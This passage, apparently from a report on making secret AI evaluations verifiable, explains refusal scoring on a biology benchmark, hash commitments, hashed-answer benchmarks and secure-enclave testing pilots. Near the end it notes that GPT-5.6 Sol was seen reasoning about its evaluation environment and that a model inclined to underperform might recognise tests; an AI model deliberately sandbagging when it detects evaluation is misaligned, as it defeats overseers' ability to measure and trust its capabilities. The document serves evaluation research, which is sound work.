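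The two accounts imply different scores for GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio. The April report gave a pre-release version 53%, but if Sol's 68% was nine points higher, GPT-5.5 must have scored about 59%. The released model may have been better than the pre-release one, or SecureBio may have changed the settings. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether the gain was nine points or 15.

The April report also found a problem with scoring refusals. GPT-5.5's responses sometimes began with a refusal and then gave part of the answer. Suppose a model refuses in six of ten attempts, but three of those refusals contain the right answer, and its other four attempts are all correct. It scores 40% if refusals count as failures, 70% if the grader looks only at the content, and 100% if the grader leaves refusals out. SecureBio published results for one set of agent tasks both with refusals counted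 as zero and with refusals left out. An evaluator that published a single figure from a secret test would have to say how it had scored refusals.

### Proving that a text has not changed

Cryptography can make some of an evaluator's promises checkable. A *hash function* is a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, or to recover a text from its hash unless the text is easy to guess.

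An evaluator can use this to make a *hash commitment*, which fixes a secret text now so that the evaluator can prove later what it contained:

1. The evaluator writes down the questions, the answer key and the score that would cause concern. Call this text $m$.
2. It adds a long random string $r$, computes the hash $h = H(r, m)$, and publishes $h$.
3. It runs the test and publishes the score.
4. Later it shows $r$ and $m$ to an auditor, or to everyone if the text is harmless. The auditor computes the hash and checks that it matches $h$.

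The random string prevents outsiders from guessing the hashed text. If an evaluator hashed only the sentence "The threshold is 70%", an outsider could hash that sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 and find the match almost instantly. A 128-bit random string would give the outsider about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities to try for each number.

Anthropic has used commitments like this for software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, over 99% of them still unrepaired. Describing these flaws would have helped attackers, but the claims were hard to verify without the details. So the researchers published hashes of documents describing various flaws and attack methods, and promised to reveal each document no more than 135 days after reporting the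 flaw to the people responsible for the software.

The deadline makes the promise much stronger. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said only that it would reveal the details once a fix was in place, and some flaws may never be fixed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws found by its models and knew of fixes for 629.

On that date, Anthropic's (2026) public ledger contained 7,349 commitments. An entry shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic notifies the program's maintainers. The entry then shows the flaw's severity, and it names the program only when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the entry stays on the ledger, marked as withdrawn.

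Keeping withdrawn entries stops an evaluator from secretly committing to ten different thresholds and later revealing only the convenient one. If the evaluator has to list every commitment and account for each, readers can see the other nine.

The dates in the ledger are less reliable than the hashes, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and they can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared. A hash proves only that the text hasn't changed since someone outside the company first saw the hash. It can't show that a finding is true, because the hash of a mistaken finding looks just like the hash of a real one. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings and did not confirm about 6% of them.

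### Publishing the answers in hashed form

A commitment proves something about a test afterward, but it doesn't let anyone else use the test. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed a way for any developer to test a model on sensitive questions without seeing the answers. The idea comes from how well-run websites check passwords. The site stores a hash of each password, then hashes what the user types at login and compares the two.

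In Bricman's scheme, several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An organiser sends each expert the other experts' questions, and the experts answer the ones they feel confident about and hash those answers too. The organiser, who never sees the unhashed answers, keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes agree, then publishes the remaining questions with the hashed answers. A developer can put the questions to a model, hash the model's answers and count the matches.

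Because a single different character changes the whole hash, every question must have one exact answer. That rules out most questions about why an experiment failed, which are among the more informative ones in biology.

The answers must also be hard to guess. If a question has four options, an attacker can hash all four and see which one matches. For longer lists, the attacker's work depends on the number of possible answers $N$, the time $t$ to compute each hash, and the number of processors $c$:

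$$\text{time to try every answer} = \frac{N\,t}{c}$$

Evaluators can choose a deliberately slow hash function to increase $t$. Bricman describes settings that take about a minute per hash on one core of an ordinary processor. With one processor, trying every answer would take:

| Possible answers | One second per hash | One minute per hash |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 6.9 days |
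| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 1.9 years |

A hundred processors would cut the 11.6 days to less than three hours, but Bricman's settings also require a lot of memory for each hash, which makes running many at once more expensive. Because the scheme mixes the question into the hash, an attacker has to start again for every question. An honest developer needs only one hash per answer, so even at a minute each, a test of 500 questions takes just over eight hours.

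This protection gets weaker as AI models improve, even if computers get no faster, because better models make the answers easier to guess. A model whose first guess is seldom right may still often have the right answer among its hundred most likely guesses. If each guess takes a minute to check, an attacker could check all hundred in under two hours.

The questions also stay visible and can draw attention to dangerous subjects. Bricman suggests mixing in many less sensitive questions as false leads, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% and miss all of them, or score 10% and get every one right.

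The scheme also does not stop a developer from deliberately overstating or understating its score. Bricman thinks cryptographic methods might eventually let a developer prove that a particular model got a particular result, but these methods were still at an early stage in 2023.

### Running a private test on a private model

An evaluator who tests a hosted model has to send the questions, including those in a holdout set, to the developer's computers. The developer may promise to keep no record of them, but they could still leak by accident. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but then the developer would have to hand over the trained parameters, which are very valuable and might be dangerous in the wrong hands. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's parameters in order to keep a test secret.

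They propose to run the test in a *secure enclave*, a protected environment on a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a hash of the software that the enclave is running. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the key, so both sides can check the software before they send anything. A test then has five steps:

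1. One side starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but has no other special powers over it.
2. Both sides ask for the signed hash and compare it with the hash of the software they expect.
3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted on the way.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either can black out trade secrets if the software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
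5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The evaluator never gets the model and the developer never sees the questions, but both have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the company hosting the computer won't work together to cheat them.

A small trial in 2024 involved the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software organisation. It used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset. The trial tested the technical setup, but neither side had much to protect.

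The pilot that Trask and colleagues reported in November 2026 used assets that their owners wanted to keep private. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model. MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, supplied prompts that no model had processed, covering several kinds of harm, including weapons and cyberattacks. The evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies and that, according to Fortune (2026), former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested the model with its own private prompts.

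The pilot fell short of the full design. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything that ran, because part of Google's code was proprietary and would have been too difficult to replace. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every layer of the software to confirm its hash. Google made the model, owned the cloud computers and ran the service that checked the signed reports, and half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. A sceptic therefore has to trust Google more than the method is meant to require. An enclave run by a different cloud company, with its reports checked by the evaluator, would be more convincing.

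The pilot showed that two organisations would entrust valuable secrets to such a system, but the paper doesn't report how the model scored. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing needed, and the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review. The pilot used a single graphics processor. The largest models need many, and Trask and colleagues haven't yet shown that the method works at that scale.

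Even a perfect certificate would cover only the model in the enclave, so the developer could submit a weaker version and sell a stronger one. To rule this out, the servers that customers use would also need to produce a certificate for the same model.

### Whether the test was any good

None of the three methods can show that a test measures a relevant capability. An evaluator could commit to its questions in advance, run them in an enclave and prove that a model scored 61%, even if the questions had little to do with what an attacker needs, as may be true of some biology benchmarks. The methods also can't show that the model performed as well as it could. METR (2026) observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, so a model disposed to underperform on tests might recognise one.

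NIST, the American standards agency, has started a voluntary programme that scores models on blind test data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the agency warned against assuming that results on its small early set of tasks predict performance across all real-world uses.

Someone has to read secret questions to judge whether they are any good. An evaluator could publish a separate hash of each question, then let outside specialists choose a random sample to inspect in confidence. If 20 of 400 questions were faulty, a sample of 30 would have about an 80% chance of containing at least one. The hashes would prove that the specialists had seen the questions used in the test rather than a better set written for the inspection. The specialists' verdict would mean little unless they had no stake in the result and were free to announce that the test was poor.
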